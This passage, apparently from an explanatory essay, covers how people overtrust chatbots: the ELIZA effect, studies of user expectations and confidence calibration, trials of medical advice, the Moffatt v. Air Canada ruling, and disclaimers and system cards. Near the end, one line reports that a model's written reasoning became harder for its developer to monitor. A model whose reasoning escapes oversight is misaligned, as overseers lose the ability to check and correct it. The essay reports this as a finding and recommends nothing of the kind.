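Alfred's defence also assumes that people recognise loose talk. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for certain words and rearranging what the user had typed. If a user typed that she was very unhappy these days, the program could ask how long she had been very unhappy these days, but it stored no knowledge of unhappiness. Yet Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could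 talk to it in private. People now use "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of its words.

A story about one secretary isn't strong evidence. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), 2,400 people in several countries used versions of a chatbot that differed in how humanlike their design was and how sociably they talked. Each change made people rate the chatbot as more humanlike, and the two together had about twice the effect of either alone. But the changes had no significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people thought the chatbot was.

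So a developer probably can't make people overrate a chatbot's knowledge just by giving it a friendly manner. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the conversational form itself has this effect, because even the plainest version answered in fluent sentences. To test Cappelen and Dever's complaint, researchers would have to compare a chatbot with something that gives the same information without seeming to talk, such as a list of possible answers with a probability beside each.

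### Expecting a chatbot to be like a person

People learn mathematics in a certain order, so if a stranger explains a difficult piece of calculus, you can safely assume that she can add. People who use a chatbot also have to generalise from a few answers, but they may be relying on a pattern that doesn't hold for chatbots.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how users' inferences about what a model can do can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. A user tries the first model, sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it ten arithmetic problems, which it gets right. She tries the second, concludes that it is good at mathematics, and gives it ten problems each in arithmetic, single-variable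 calculus and multivariable calculus. It gets the single-variable problems wrong, so a third of her answers are wrong, even though the second model can do everything the first can and more.

To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked them to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed enough of a pattern for a small language model to predict them fairly well. People were more likely to change their estimates after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

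The researchers then used the small model's predictions to check people's expectations against the real performance of eight language models. They scored each expectation as

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's estimate that the model will get the question right, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The number α sets how much a mistake matters. When α is 1, misplaced trust and misplaced doubt count equally, and it makes sense to use the model when b is above 50%. When α is 99, as it might be for medical advice, it makes sense only when b is above 99%.

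When mistakes and successes were weighted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. At the 99% threshold it matched them worst, scoring 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, matched them best, scoring 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, which seems too strong a conclusion from a difference of about 0.01. At such a high threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and both scores imply that people would have given the model a roughly 60% chance of answering those correctly. The failure is much the same for every model tested, but it is still serious, because people expected success slightly more often than not on questions the models got wrong.

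Some individual cases are more persuasive than the averages. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out how much of an extra $100 of income people would spend, but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It kept track of which footballer was playing in which position in one puzzle, but failed to do so in a nearly identical one. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would correctly answer the question it went on to miss.

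All eight models are old now, and the researchers expect people to get better at this with experience. But the models also keep changing, so what people learn about one may not apply to the next.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Users might not need to predict a chatbot's mistakes if they could recognise them when they saw them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether 301 people could do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question and a language model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers deliberately included many questions about which the models were unsure, so the models were right only about 50% to 63% of the time.

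The researchers compared the participants' estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which ordinary users never see. When one correct and one wrong answer were chosen at random, the model's probability was higher for the correct one 75% to 78% of the time, while the participants' estimates were higher for it only about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The model's probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the participants.

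People trusted longer explanations slightly more than short ones but were no better at telling which answers were right. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

The researchers also had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the phrase matched the model's own probability, people's estimates became noticeably more accurate. This suggests that matching the phrase to the model's probability is an easy but limited remedy. The participants' own answers did not improve, because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. In real life they could look it up or ask somebody.

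The remedy also depends on the model's confidence roughly matching its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

### Medical advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. Four doctors rated 44% of the model's answers as low in accuracy. In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under his skin. The doctor said no and described the usual treatment. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

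Laypeople correctly identified whether an answer came from a doctor or the AI only about half the time, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They rated the inaccurate AI answers roughly as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. The model was an early one. A current model would presumably give fewer bad answers, but people would not necessarily be better at spotting them.

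Judging a finished answer is also easier than getting one. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) describes a randomised trial that Andrew Bean, the first author of the review of benchmarks, ran at Oxford with a different group of colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a condition that might be responsible and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

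| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with chatbots did no better than people without them. Many users left out important symptoms, as patients do. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition, but they also mentioned others, and users didn't know which to pick.

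A hospital manager who saw only the 94.9% figure might reasonably have bought the chatbot for her patients. The figure was correct, but it measured how the chatbot performed when a researcher gave it a complete and orderly account of the medical problem. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, as a developer might do to test such a product cheaply. The simulated patients did better than the real people, so that test would also have missed the difficulty real people had.

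The participants were not ill, and the chatbots dated from 2024. A newer chatbot that asked more questions might do much better, but researchers would have to repeat the trial with human participants to find out.

### What "nobody understands" means

Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* is one source of the common remark that nobody understands how AI works. Others say the workings are well known. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. This description makes the workings sound understood.

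Lucie's bank shows how both sides can have a point. Its SmartCredit network has ten layers of 128 units, with about 150,000 connections between them. The bank knows how SmartCredit works in the sense that it could build another one. It can also tell Lucie how it trained the network on millions of old cases, and show her every multiplication that led from her data to the number 550. But when she asks why she can't have a mortgage, the bank doesn't know whether it was because of her late credit card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

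Amodei was writing about Lucie's kind of question. His example was a model that summarises a financial document, where nobody can say precisely why it uses certain words rather than others or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He wrote the essay to argue that interpretability research was making progress and that there should be more of it, and he didn't mean that developers know nothing. Bender and colleagues were explaining how such systems come to produce text at all. One can accept their description of training without knowing what any particular network has learned.

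Both remarks mislead people who take them further than this. Developers can predict a large network's loss before they train it, and Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude adds two numbers, so it would be wrong to conclude from "nobody understands these systems" that anything could be going on inside them, or that one person's guess is as good as another's. Knowing what a network was trained to do also doesn't tell you the limits of what it learned. People who hear that a chatbot only predicts the next word may assume that it can't do anything that requires intermediate steps, but Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with state capitals is good evidence that it can.

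Developers know how they made their AI systems and can predict some of what the systems will do, but they usually can't explain why a system gave a particular answer.

### Who answers for a mistake

A company might also want to treat its chatbot's behaviour as nobody's fault. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could buy a normal ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. He did so, and the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct policy.

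In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure it was accurate. It also found that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another.

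The tribunal settled in practice the question of who is speaking when a program prints a sentence, which Alfred had found awkward. It did so without finding out how the chatbot worked, or even whether it was a language model. A company can be responsible for a wrong answer from its product without understanding why the product gave it.

This was an easy case in some respects. The airline knew its own policy, so nobody could dispute that the answer was wrong, and the loss was small and precisely known. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Someone who followed bad medical advice from a general chatbot would have a harder time proving what a reasonable developer should have known, especially if the developer had warned against relying on it.

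### Warnings and system cards

Such warnings have become rare in the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, and 0.97% in 2025. For questions about medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The paper recommends requiring a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the severity of the case and the type of question.

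It didn't measure whether disclaimers change what people believe, and there is some reason to doubt that they would help much. Galactica carried warnings that its output might be unreliable, but Meta still took down the public demo after criticism. Labels can affect trust, since Shekar and colleagues found that people trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. But the same warning on every answer can't help people tell good answers from bad ones.

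Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong. If all 100 carry the same disclaimer, the reader learns that she should be careful, which she may already know, and she will probably soon stop noticing the disclaimer. If the chatbot instead marks 20 answers as doubtful, including eight of the ten wrong ones, then 40% of the marked answers are wrong but only 2.5% of the others, so she knows which answers to check first. This is why the phrases in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment worked when they varied with the model's confidence. Disclaimers that adapt to the severity of a case could show readers when a mistake would do the most harm, but they would also have to reflect the model's confidence to show where a mistake is likely.

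System cards contain far more information than a disclaimer, but hardly any users read them, and none of these studies tested whether the cards affect what people believe. They probably matter mainly through the few people who do read them. For example, Reuel and Hardy could not have told the public that the size of the hallucination test was missing if there had been no system card to check.

Developers do publish unwelcome findings. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI reported that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and said it took the decline seriously. This appears far below the opening, which calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A reader who stops after the first few paragraphs will get a different impression from one who reaches the end.

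Chen, the benchmark researcher at Snorkel AI, would like companies to report what changed about a test whenever they revise a published score. That would be easy, and it would have spared OpenAI some suspicion in September.

### Rewriting a claim

Journalists and developers could avoid much of this confusion by attaching the conditions to the claim. OpenAI's sentence about ARC-AGI-3 takes up one line. It names the benchmark and the score but leaves out the harness, the comparison with earlier models under the same conditions, and the kind of task involved. ARC Prize's table and description supply most of what is missing, and TNW supplies the comparison with Sol. A fuller version might read:

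In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that players must work out without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the same set-up, which ARC Prize uses to compare all models. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, Astra scored up to 99.9%. ARC Prize published one score for each setting, without a margin of error. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so the scores do not show how well Astra handles tasks that lack them.
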